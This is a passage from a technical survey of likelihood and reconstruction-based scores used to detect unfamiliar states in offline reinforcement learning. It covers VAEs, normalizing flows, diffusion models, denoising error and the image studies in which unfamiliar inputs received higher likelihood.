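Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, tighten the bound by drawing k codes for each state. For each code they compute the weight w = p(x, z)/q(z|x), and the score is the logarithm of the average weight. With one code, the expected score is the ELBO. They prove that as k grows, the expected score never decreases, never exceeds log p(x), and approaches log p(x) if the weights are bounded.

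Suppose half of the encoder's codes have weight 0.019 and half have weight 0.001. The likelihood is the mean weight, 0.01, so log p(x) = −4.61. The ELBO is the mean of the two logarithms, −5.44. With two codes the expected score is −5.02, which halves the gap, and with 50 codes the gap is below 0.01. The improvement is larger when most codes have low weights. Burda and colleagues describe an encoder that places only 20% of its codes in the right region. The ELBO penalizes the other 80% heavily, but with 20 codes the chance that all 20 miss that region is about 1%.

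The bound holds only for the average over random codes. In the example, a single draw of the larger weight gives a score of −3.96, which is above the true log-likelihood. Scoring the same state twice can therefore give different values, so a state near the threshold may pass once and fail the next time.

### Reconstruction error and its blind spot

Some detectors use only the reconstruction error, the distance between x and the decoder's output. It is the only score an ordinary autoencoder provides, because such a model has no distribution over codes. These detectors assume that a network trained to compress familiar states into a short code will reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. However, reconstruction error is not a density, and it can be zero arbitrarily far from the data.

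A linear autoencoder can reconstruct a state perfectly even when that state is far from all the training data. Suppose the stored states are pairs (x, y) scattered evenly around the line y = x, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1 in each coordinate. If the code is a single number, the best encoder computes c = (x + y)/2, and the best decoder returns (c, c). A typical stored state, (1.0, 1.2), comes back as (1.1, 1.1), an error of 0.14. The state (100, 100) has the code 100 and comes back as (100, 100), an error of zero. The autoencoder has learned the direction in which the data vary but not how far they extend, and more data near the line would not change this. It also misses gaps along the line, so if the data formed two clusters around (−1, −1) and (1, 1), the empty point (0, 0) would still have zero error.

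The full ELBO corrects the first of these failures but not the second. In a linear VAE for the same data, (100, 100) has a code of about 100, so the KL term lowers its score by about 5,000. But (0, 0) has a code at the center of p(z), where the KL term is smallest. Using the exact log-likelihood doesn't fix this, because a linear VAE's density is a single Gaussian, which ranks states by a Mahalanobis distance and can't represent separate clusters. A nonlinear decoder can represent clusters, but isn't guaranteed to.

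Using reconstruction error to measure familiarity also depends on the code being too short to copy the input. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (Tumay, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GORMPO, a method that trains a VAE with 16 code numbers. For one of its tasks, a simulated hopping robot, the input has only 14 numbers (the next state and the action). An ordinary autoencoder of that size could copy every input without error, familiar or not. GORMPO avoids this by using the importance-weighted estimate as its score.

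### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow avoids the integral over codes by using an invertible function f, so that each state corresponds to exactly one code of the same length. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (2016) gives the change-of-variables formula,

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p_Z is a simple density, usually a standard Gaussian, and ∂f/∂x is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The determinant measures how much f stretches the volume around x. If f squeezes a large region of state space into a small region of code space, the probability there is spread thin, and the density is low.

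Both terms are necessary, as the earlier example of six states at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0 shows. Five-sixths of the probability lies below the gap between 0.4 and 2.0, so an increasing f has to map the whole gap to codes near 0.97, the point with five-sixths of a standard Gaussian below it. The first term is −1.39 there and −1.87 at the recorded state 2.0, whose code of about 1.38 is farther from the Gaussian's center. The first term alone would therefore make the empty gap look more familiar than a recorded state. If f rises by just 0.01 across the gap, which is 1.6 wide, the second term is log(0.01/1.6) = −5.1, and the gap correctly gets a low density of about 0.0016.

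Computing the determinant of an arbitrary matrix takes time proportional to the cube of its size. RealNVP, the flow that the 2016 paper introduces, avoids this with coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, copies the first part u₁, and shifts and scales the second part u₂ by amounts that depend only on the first:

v₁ = u₁, v₂ = t(u₁) + exp(s(u₁)) · u₂.

Here s and t are ordinary neural networks. They need not be invertible, because recovering u₂ as (v₂ − t(u₁)) · exp(−s(u₁)) only requires running them forward again. The Jacobian is triangular, so the logarithm of its determinant is the sum of the outputs of s. Later layers copy different coordinates, so every coordinate eventually changes.

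Suppose a state has two coordinates, u = (1, 3), and the networks return s = −0.69 and t = −1. The layer halves the second coordinate and subtracts 1, which gives v = (1, 0.5). If this is the only layer, the Gaussian term is −2.46, the volume term is −0.69, and the log-likelihood is −3.15.

*Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) notes that RealNVP needs one pass to compute a density and one pass to generate a sample. The paper's masked autoregressive flow is more flexible and also computes a density in one pass, but it needs as many passes as there are coordinates to generate a sample. Slow sampling doesn't matter for a familiarity score, which uses only the density. An inverse autoregressive flow would be slow to query because it generates a sample in one pass but needs as many passes as there are coordinates to compute the density of a given state.

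A flow can also be continuous. Tumay and colleagues use one in which an ordinary differential equation, dz/dν = g(z, ν), carries Gaussian noise z(0) to a state x = z(1). To score x, a numerical solver runs the equation backward to find z(0) and computes

log p(x) = log p₀(z(0)) − ∫ Tr(∂g/∂z) dν,

where p₀ is the Gaussian density and the trace Tr, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the rate at which volume expands. In one dimension, g = 0.693z doubles every distance over the interval from 0 to 1. The state x = 4 then comes from z(0) = 2, and its log-likelihood is −2.92 − 0.69 = −3.61, the same as for a Gaussian with standard deviation 2. This model needs no special layers because solutions of a smooth equation never cross, which makes the transformation invertible. Its likelihood is exact apart from the solver's numerical error and, in implementations that estimate the trace by random sampling,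 the sampling error.

Flows can fail on data that are not truly continuous. *BRUNO* (2018) points out that RealNVP must treat its inputs as continuous random variables. The lunar lander's leg-contact flags are always exactly 0 or 1, so a flow can keep raising its training likelihood by concentrating the density more and more tightly around those two values. The flags may then dominate the score. States that lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface cause the same problem. Adding a little noise to the data before training limits how high the density can rise.

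### Diffusion models

A diffusion model resembles a VAE with many layers of codes and an encoder that does no learning. The encoder just adds Gaussian noise in K small steps, about 1,000 in GORMPO, until almost nothing of the state remains. After k steps the noisy state is

x_k = √ᾱ_k · x + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ_k falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. A network receives x_k and k and predicts ε, and training minimizes the squared error of this prediction. To generate data, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step.

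Its log-likelihood also has a variational lower bound, with one term for each step. Each term is a KL divergence between two Gaussians. One describes the slightly less noisy state x_{k−1} given both x_k and the original x, and the other is the model's prediction from x_k alone. If they have the same variance, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by twice that variance, which works out as a weighted squared error in the predicted noise. Apart from small terms at the two ends of the sequence, the bound is

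log p(x) ≥ C − Σ_k w_k · E‖ε − ε_θ(x_k, k)‖²,

where ε_θ is the network's prediction and the constant C and weights w_k depend only on the noise schedule. A state scores badly if the network predicts the noise on it badly.

The sum over all steps is only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, although Tumay and colleagues describe it as exact. To save time, they use only 20 to 50 noise levels. Simply dropping the other terms would leave out penalties, so the result could exceed the true log-likelihood. Treating the selected levels as a shorter sequence with larger steps gives a valid bound for that shorter model, though usually a loose one.

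The resulting values are hard to interpret as log-likelihoods. On held-out data from a simulated walking robot, with inputs of 23 numbers, the average negative log-likelihood was −21 for RealNVP and 750,839 for the diffusion model. Under a standard Gaussian, a point would have to be about 255 standard deviations from the center in every coordinate to score that poorly. Tumay and colleagues attribute the diffusion model's high values to a bound computed with few steps, though very large weights on the low-noise terms may also contribute. They also report a kernel score of 0.9, but a Gaussian kernel estimate with their bandwidth of 1 in 23 dimensions has a negative log-likelihood of at least 21.1 everywhere, so the score probably leaves out the normalizing constant. Because the scales differ so much, a threshold or penalty weight chosen for one model cannot be used for another.

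### Denoising error

In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present DOSER, a method that uses a score that takes less compute. DOSER draws a noise scale σ, adds noise of that size to the state, and has the network predict the original state in a single step. The score is the distance between the prediction and the original. Wang, Zhou and colleagues prefer this score to a likelihood partly because image models have assigned high likelihoods to unfamiliar images. Like reconstruction error, the score is not a density.

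For a finite dataset, the denoiser with the smallest expected squared error predicts a weighted average of the stored states. State xᵢ has the Gaussian kernel weight exp(−‖x_σ − xᵢ‖²/2σ²), where x_σ is the noisy input and σ is the bandwidth. With σ = 0.2 and the six states from before, the average error is about 0.1 at 2.1, 0.2 at 0.5 and 0.7 at 1.2. The error is correctly largest in the gap, at 1.2. However, it ranks 2.1 as more familiar than 0.5, while a kernel density with the same bandwidth ranks 0.5 as more familiar. They disagree because the error measures the distance to a local average of the data, not how many records lie there.

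At very low noise, this perfect denoiser returns the nearest stored state, so its error is the nearest-neighbor distance r₁. At very high noise, it returns the mean of the whole dataset, so its error is the distance from that mean.

A trained network behaves differently, especially at low noise. DOSER computes its prediction by adding a fixed fraction of the noisy input to a scaled network output. At the lowest noise scale, 0.02, it keeps 99.8% of the input and multiplies the network output by 0.02. The network would have to output about 50 to move an unfamiliar state by one unit, but fitting the stored states only requires outputs of around 1. Most unfamiliar states therefore come back nearly unchanged, with a small error. DOSER draws noise scales between 0.02 and 80, centered on 0.5, so the error for one state depends heavily on the draw. Wang and colleagues say that using several noise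 scales makes detection more robust, but each extra scale requires another pass through the network.

### What training leaves undetermined

Maximum-likelihood training raises the average log-likelihood of the stored states. It affects the density elsewhere only because the density must integrate to 1, so any probability the model puts in an empty region leaves less for the stored states.

Maximum-likelihood training only weakly discourages a model from assigning probability to regions without data. If a model moves 1% of its probability into such a region, the log-likelihood of each stored state drops by −log 0.99, or about 0.01. If the region has a volume of one millionth, the average density there is 10,000, which may be far higher than at any stored state. A held-out test set from the same process would not reveal the error, because it contains no states from that region. A normalizing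 flow computes the exact density under its model, but that density can still be wrong for the process that generated the data.

GORMPO's theoretical guarantee assumes that the model's log density is within a fixed error of the true log density for every state-action pair. Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this assumption theoretically. It is false outside the support of the true density for any finite error, because the true log density there is minus infinity and the model's is finite.

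Such narrow spikes are unlikely because neural networks tend to vary smoothly, so the score away from the recorded states depends on smoothness and architecture rather than data. In the example with the line y = x, an autoencoder with a linear encoder reconstructs (100, 100) with zero error. If the encoder's output instead levels off at 3, the autoencoder would return about (3, 3), an error of about 137. Both can fit the recorded states almost equally well. Ordinary autoencoders are even less constrained than flows or VAEs, since reconstructing an empty region well need not make them reconstruct the recorded states any worse.

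Diffusion models are a partial exception, because adding noise creates training inputs outside the data. With 17 coordinates and a noise scale of 0.5, a noisy input typically lies about 2 units from the original state. The network therefore gets some training in how to return to the data from nearby empty regions, but only at noise scales large enough to reach them.

### Computation per query

None of these models has to search the dataset to score a state, but their computation varies by a factor of several thousand. The estimates below use the network sizes that Tumay and colleagues list, for an input of 23 numbers.

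| Score | Relation to the model's log-likelihood | Multiplications per query |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, one code | Lower bound on average | 0.16 million |
| VAE, 50 codes | Tighter lower bound on average | 4 million |
| VAE reconstruction error | Not a density | 0.16 million |
| RealNVP, six layers | Exact | about 0.45 million |
| Continuous flow | Exact up to numerical error | 0.3 million per solver evaluation, plus the trace |
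| Diffusion, 1,000 steps | Lower bound on average | 600 million |
| Diffusion, 20–50 steps | Loose bound, or none if terms are dropped | 12–30 million |
| Denoising error, one noise scale | Not a density | 0.6 million |

A plain nearest-neighbor scan of a million stored inputs of this size computes 23 million coordinate differences. The shortened diffusion bound therefore takes about as much computation as the scan, and the full bound takes about 26 times as much.

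These differences in computation per query may matter little during training, where other work takes most of the time. On one running-robot dataset, Tumay and colleagues' whole training runs averaged 380 minutes with the diffusion model, 439 with the kernel estimate, 478 with the VAE and 614 with RealNVP, although the RealNVP times varied widely. The diffusion model had the shortest runs even though its queries take the most computation. The computation per query matters more on a robot that has to score every state before its next action.

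## Image experiments in which unfamiliar inputs received higher likelihood

Even an exact likelihood can rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, and the best-known evidence comes from images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested flows, VAEs and the PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. After training on photographs of animals and vehicles, all three gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to such photographs. A detector that flags low likelihoods would accept nearly all the house numbers.

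### The house-number result

The training set, CIFAR-10, consists of 32 × 32 color photographs with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. The house numbers came from SVHN, whose images are the same size. The main model was Glow, a flow that combines coupling layers like RealNVP's with learned mixing of the color channels.

Nalisnick and colleagues report likelihoods in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Glow averaged 3.386 on its training photographs, 3.464 on held-out photographs and 2.389 on house numbers. The last two differ by 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over a whole image, which is a factor of about 2^3300 in density. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of grayscale pictures of clothing, averaged 2.958 on held-out clothing and 1.833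 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Models trained on CelebA (faces) and ImageNet (varied photographs) also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to images from their own datasets.

With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the failure occurs in only one direction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, report an AUROC of 0.055 for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, and 0.991 for one trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. Reversing the score would fix the first result but make others worse. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, tested a CIFAR-10 model on random noise and got an AUROC of 1.000, which a reversed score would turn into 0.

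Nalisnick and colleagues also ruled out some simple causes. House numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a Gaussian term and a volume term. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be for unfamiliar images, but the volume term was high enough to outweigh it. Yet when they rebuilt Glow so that its volume term was the same for every image, house numbers still had the higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the result.

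### Unfamiliar images that vary less

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by how much the two sets of images vary. Let p* be the training distribution and q the unfamiliar one, and suppose they have the same mean. A second-order expansion of the model's log density around that mean gives

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)},

where Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices and H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean. Near a peak the log density curves downward, so unfamiliar data that vary less than the training data have a higher average log-likelihood.

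For example, suppose the model is a standard Gaussian that fits its training data perfectly. For the training data, each coordinate lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.5 nats (units of the natural logarithm) relative to the peak. For unfamiliar data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25, each coordinate lowers it by only 0.125 nats. The unfamiliar data's average log-likelihood is therefore higher by 0.375 nats per coordinate, or about 1,150 nats over 3,072 coordinates.

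For the constant-volume Glow, the formula reduces to a weighted sum of the variance differences in the three color channels. Summed over pixels, the variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. The weights are squares, so they can't be negative, and SVHN has the lower variance in every channel. The formula therefore predicts higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the network has learned, which is consistent with the failure of the five-model average. It also correctly predicts that moving pixel values toward mid-gray raises an image's likelihood, and that the ImageNet model assigns the highest likelihood to SVHN, which has the lowest variance.

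Variance per pixel cannot be the whole explanation. Serrà and colleagues made one set of images in which every pixel has its own random color and another in which each image is a single random color. Both sets have a variance of about 0.083 at each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.06 for CIFAR-10. A formula that uses only these variances would predict lower likelihoods for both sets than for CIFAR-10. Yet a PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN) trained on CIFAR-10 gave the single-color images an average log-likelihood of −0.25 bits per dimension, compared with −2.21 for held-out CIFAR-10 photographs and −8.22 for the images with random pixels.

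Correlations between pixels account for this difference. Suppose two neighboring pixels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 in the training data. Under a Gaussian with this covariance, moving both pixels up from the mean by one standard deviation lowers the log-likelihood by 0.5 nats, while moving one up and the other down lowers it by 100 nats. Single-color images change all pixels together, which lowers the log-likelihood only slightly, while noise changes them independently, which lowers it far more. The general formula accounts for this effect because Σ includes the covariances between pixels, but the simplified version for the constant-volume Glow leaves them out.

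*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a simple multivariate Gaussian can also assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images, so the failure does not require a neural network. In *InFlow*, Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021) show that a RealNVP whose weights start at zero assigns higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to CelebA faces before any training. Coupling layers with zero weights return their input unchanged, so this ranking probably comes from the model's Gaussian base distribution alone.

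Kumar and colleagues add a switch to each coupling layer. A two-sample test compares new images with a sample of the training images, and if the two sets differ significantly, the switch turns off the layer's transformation. The difference in likelihood between familiar and unfamiliar images then depends mostly on the two-sample test, which would work as a detector without the flow.

### Image complexity

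Serrà and colleagues propose that likelihood mostly measures how simple an image is. They estimate an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. Across twelve datasets, they find correlations between −0.90 and −0.96 between this estimate and the log-likelihoods of models trained on CIFAR-10. For models trained on FashionMNIST, the correlations are weaker, between −0.75 and −0.78.

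They also tried to vary complexity alone by averaging random noise over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose with each increase in block size. But averaging also reduces variance. The average of a 2 × 2 block of independent pixels has a quarter of the variance of one pixel, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of variance. The comparison between noise and single-color images is better evidence because it holds the variance at each pixel constant.

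Their remedy subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the negative log-likelihood:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

Suppose a familiar photograph takes 3.4 bits per dimension under the model and 4.5 after compression, and a house number takes 2.4 and 2.5. The house number has the higher likelihood, so likelihood alone ranks it as more familiar. S, the model's bits minus the compressor's, is −1.1 for the photograph and −0.1 for the house number, so the corrected score ranks the photograph as more familiar. S is a likelihood ratio in which the compressor acts as a general model of all images, so a low value means the trained model fits the image much better than a general one.

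The table gives AUROCs for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The two-sided score measures how far the log-likelihood is from its average, in either direction.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Compressed size alone | Two-sided score | Corrected score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colors | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
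| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.576 | 0.736 |

On images of house numbers, likelihood performs hardly better than file size. The correction helps on every dataset in the table, but the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 overstates its performance. Serrà and colleagues compare unfamiliar images with the training images, and even held-out CIFAR-10 photographs score 0.618 in that comparison instead of the ideal 0.5. PixelCNN++ fits its training set less closely, and its corrected score on CIFAR-100 is only 0.535.

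Results also depend on the compressor. For a Glow trained on clothing and tested on digits, S has an AUROC of 0.997 with the modern format FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. The paper suggests that larger models improve the score, but the results for its largest model are labeled as PNG and match the FLIF results in another table. Some of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from using FLIF.

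A related remedy by Ren and colleagues replaces the compressor with a second generative model trained on randomly altered copies of the training images. This model is meant to learn only the background, so dividing by its likelihood should cancel the background's influence. For this method, Serrà and colleagues list AUROCs of 0.912 on house numbers and 0.997 on digits. Unlike a compressor, the second model needs extra training and has settings to tune.

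### Predicting pixels from their neighbors

Kirichenko and colleagues trace the high likelihoods to the way coupling layers shift and scale some pixels based on the others. Larger scale factors raise the volume term, but they also push the output away from the center of the Gaussian unless the shift has brought the pixel close to zero. If the network can predict a pixel to within 0.01, it can multiply the error by 100, still output about 1, and gain log 100, or 4.6 nats. If the error is 0.1, it can multiply by only 10, which gains 2.3 nats.

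The usual checkerboard arrangement lets a layer predict each pixel from its immediate neighbors, which tend to have similar colors in almost any picture. A flow trained only on clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits well, and its scale factors were largest in plain backgrounds. Simple images score highly because large patches of one color are easy to predict in this way.

A flow can learn to predict pixels accurately even without seeing their neighbors. Kirichenko and colleagues built one whose layers alternately transform the top half of the image based on the bottom half and the bottom based on the top. The first layer predicted poorly, but later layers reproduced each half almost perfectly, even for digits. Since the bottom of an unknown digit does not determine its top, earlier layers must have stored information about one half in the other. The flow could therefore raise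 the likelihood by passing information between its layers.

Two changes to the architecture made this harder. One routes information through several layers before it can return to the part of the image it came from, and the other forces the shift and scale networks through a narrow bottleneck. With a bottleneck of 10 or 50 numbers, a flow trained on clothing gave digits much lower likelihoods than clothing. Both changes also reduced the problem for flows trained on faces, but house numbers still received slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

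Coupling layers cannot be the general cause, because VAEs and PixelCNNs don't have them and also assign higher likelihood to some unfamiliar images. Dependence between neighboring pixels is a better candidate, since all these models can capture it, as can a Gaussian with the right covariance.

Kirichenko and colleagues obtained their largest improvement by changing the input. They ran each image through EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted a RealNVP to the resulting 1,792 features. AUROCs were at least 0.999 for five of the six pairs of datasets. For the sixth, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, the AUROC was 0.733, compared with 0.060 for a RealNVP on pixels. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so high dimension alone doesn't cause the pixel model's failure. However, the classifier had learned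 from ImageNet which visual differences matter, which the CIFAR-10 photographs alone would not have taught it.

### Separate clusters and the choice of prior

A flow that transforms a single Gaussian cannot completely separate two clusters of data. The transformation is continuous and invertible, so it cannot split the Gaussian in two, and some probability must remain between the clusters. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) demonstrate this in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* with two clusters of points in a plane. A flow with a standard Gaussian as its prior (the simple distribution that it transforms) assigned an average log-likelihood of −3.25 to the clusters and −4.87 to points in the gap.

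This failure is milder than the one on images, since the order is still correct on average, but many alarms would still miss points in the gap. If the log-likelihood within each cluster varied as it does for a two-dimensional Gaussian, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would be about −5.2, and an average point from the gap would not trigger the alarm. A prior with two separate Gaussians lowered the average log-likelihood in the gap to −40.11.

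On images, Kamoi and Kobayashi trained models on two kinds of clothing, trousers and sneakers, and assigned each to its own component of the prior. This lowered the average log-likelihood of handwritten digits under Glow from −1,372 to −2,680, well below that of clothing. Separating the clusters explains only part of the result. A Glow trained on sneakers alone, with a single Gaussian prior, had no second cluster in its training data but still gave the digits −1,595. Kamoi and Kobayashi suggest that placing the components far apart also moves unfamiliar inputs out of the prior's dense regions.

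The method needs labels or a clustering algorithm to assign the training data to components, and it works best when the images within each cluster are similar. On selected groups of CIFAR-10 photographs, it lowered the likelihood of house-number images, but only slightly for Glow.

### Typical sets

Even a perfect model can give its highest density to inputs that it practically never generates. In a standard Gaussian with d coordinates, the log density is a constant minus half the squared distance from the origin. A sample's squared distance is the sum of d squared coordinates, each with a mean of 1, so it averages d. With d = 100, samples lie near radius 10, and their log density is on average 50 nats below the peak. The density at the origin is about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, times that of a typical sample, but the chance that a sample falls within distance 1 of the origin is only about 10⁻⁸⁰ because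 a ball of that radius has so little volume in 100 dimensions.

The typical set consists of inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average, the entropy. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose checking whether new inputs belong to this set. For a batch of M inputs they compute

|(1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H|,

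where H is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. They set the threshold by drawing many batches of the same size from held-out familiar data. Both unusually low and unusually high likelihoods then count as evidence against the batch.

Larger batches help because random variation averages out. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian, the log density of a sample has a standard deviation of about 7 nats, so a shift of 5 nats in a single input is within normal variation. The average of 25 independent samples has a standard deviation of 1.4 nats, so a 5-nat shift in that average is easy to notice.

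With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of familiar batches. The two-sided score in the table above is close to a typicality test on a single image. Its AUROC is 0.845 on house numbers but only 0.458 on faces, which is worse than both chance and the ordinary likelihood.

A test that uses only the likelihood cannot distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs when both have the same distribution of likelihoods. This happened with a Glow trained on faces and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, and with a PixelCNN trained on clothing, which gave pictures of letters (NotMNIST) almost the same likelihoods as clothing. The test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters.

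The Gaussian example also doesn't describe what happens inside Glow. In Nalisnick and colleagues' 2018 measurements, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, which suggests that house numbers don't map closer to the center of the Gaussian. If they mapped to the center, their distance from it would reveal them, but a detector based on that distance flagged only 35% of batches of 25 house numbers, compared with 100% for the typicality test. With a Glow trained on clothing, the same detector flagged no batches of digits.

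### High density with little probability

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) attributes the failure to intrinsic dimension, since a small probability concentrated near a thin surface can produce a very high density. For example, if the familiar states fill a 17-dimensional unit cube, their density is about 1. If the model puts one millionth of its probability on a flat unit square with a thickness of 0.001 in each of the other 15 directions, the density there is 10³⁹. The model would still generate a state on the square only once in a million samples.

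The proposed remedy sets one threshold for the likelihood and another for the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the model's distribution extends around the input. An input with a high likelihood but a low local dimension counts as unfamiliar. The method clearly outperformed likelihood alone in the paper's experiments. Estimators of local dimension disagree strongly on image datasets, but according to the paper, detection probably only requires that the estimates rank inputs correctly.

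Another explanation is the limited information in the training data. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that many density models fit the same training set, and that maximum likelihood training selects one of them without measuring how much their likelihoods for a new input differ.

An ensemble should help if disagreement between models signals an unfamiliar input. Choi and colleagues penalized such disagreement using the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion. Serrà and colleagues list the method's AUROC on house numbers as 1.000, but Nalisnick and colleagues report in the typicality paper that they could not reproduce its performance. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows did not work, but this is weaker evidence against using disagreement, because an average does not measure it. The failure does show that all five networks shared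 the same bias.

Training on examples of unfamiliar data can help a model separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of house numbers. It separated the two sets clearly, which shows that the architecture was flexible enough to do so, but it still gave faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. They cite better results by Hendrycks and colleagues, who trained a PixelCNN to lower the likelihood of a large, varied set of small images. That model gave CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than all the other test sets. A robot designer could try the same method with random joint positions from a simulator, but the RealNVP result suggests that the examples would have to be very varied.

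### Which causes carry over to robot states

Offline reinforcement learning researchers have not agreed on how to respond to these findings. Of two methods from 2026, DOSER avoids likelihoods partly because of the findings, while GORMPO still uses likelihoods and likelihood bounds. Whether the image results also apply to control depends on which of their causes are specific to pixel data.

The checkerboard mechanism doesn't carry over directly to joint angles, because they have no grid of similar neighbors. A weaker form could still arise if a state contains redundant measurements. For example, if a robot's state lists both its joint angles and the height of its foot above its hip, geometry ties the height to the angles in every posture. If a flow learns this relation well enough to apply it beyond its training data, the relation raises the likelihood it assigns to unfamiliar postures too.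 File compression has no obvious counterpart for a list of 17 numbers, but a second density model fitted to a much broader range of states could replace the compressor in a likelihood ratio.

The variance argument applies to any data. Suppose a walking robot's state has 17 coordinates, nine of them velocities, and the model treats them as independent Gaussians, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The robot falls and lies still at a tilt three standard deviations from the mean. The tilt lowers the log density by 4 nats relative to an average state, but the nine zero velocities raise it by 4.5. If the other coordinates have typical values, the fallen robot gets a slightly higher likelihood than a typical walking state. A flow that has learned how velocities depend on posture may avoid this error, since a steady gait never brings all the joints to rest at once.

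Kamoi and Kobayashi's two-dimensional example shows that unfamiliar inputs can receive high likelihood when the data form separate clusters, so a dataset that mixes several gaits may have the same problem. Intrinsic dimension also matters because robot states often lie near low-dimensional surfaces, but a low local dimension does not always mean that a state is unfamiliar. If every episode starts in nearly the same posture, the starting states have a very low local dimension and are among the most familiar in the dataset.

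Typical sets matter less as the number of coordinates falls. In a standard Gaussian, the log density at the peak is √(d/2) standard deviations above its average over samples. That gap is 39 standard deviations for a CIFAR-sized image, 2.9 for 17 coordinates and 2 for the lunar lander's eight. A two-sided test on one state would therefore have much less to detect, and it could flag postures whose density is high because they are common. The test could instead use a batch of consecutive steps. Because those steps are correlated, the threshold would have to come from whole stretches of recorded trajectories, and waiting for a full batch would delay the alarm.

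Kirichenko and colleagues also tested RealNVP on two tables of particle-physics measurements, HEPMASS with 15 features and MINIBOONE with 50. Each contains two classes of events, signal and background. They trained the model on one class and treated the other as unfamiliar.

| Dataset | Trained on background | Trained on signal |
|---|---|---|
| HEPMASS | 0.838 | 0.707 |
| MINIBOONE | 0.727 | 0.876 |

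All four AUROCs are above chance, so the reversal seen on images did not occur, although the likelihoods of the two classes overlapped considerably. These tables resemble robot states in size and in having no pixel grid, but their rows are separate events rather than points on a trajectory. Before training, Kirichenko and colleagues also removed features whose values repeated too often. A similar filter would probably remove the lunar lander's leg-contact flags, so these results are little help in predicting how a flow would handle them.

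## How state-correction methods decide which states are unfamiliar

A state-correction method steers an agent back toward the recorded data, so it needs one test for whether the current state is unfamiliar and another for whether the next state is acceptable. Four of the methods below, State Deviation Correction (SDC), Out-of-sample Situation Recovery (OSR), SCAS and DASP, work only during training, and the finished policy computes no familiarity score. The method in *Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) instead computes a density at every step while a robot moves.

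| Method | Current state counts as unfamiliar if | Next state counts as acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| SDC | it is a stored state plus noise | it resembles the states recorded after the original state |
| OSR | it is a stored state plus noise | the action is one that should lead to the recorded next state |
| SCAS | it is a stored state plus noise | it is close to the recorded next state, with more weight on valuable ones |
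| DASP | it is a stored state plus noise | its estimated density is high enough |
| *Back to the Manifold* | the density at the gripper's position is low | the density there is higher than at the current position |

### Noise in place of a familiarity score

SDC, OSR, SCAS and DASP all start from a stored state s and compute

ŝ = s + σε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise in every coordinate and σ is the noise scale. Training then adjusts the policy's action at ŝ. No density or distance confirms that ŝ is unfamiliar.

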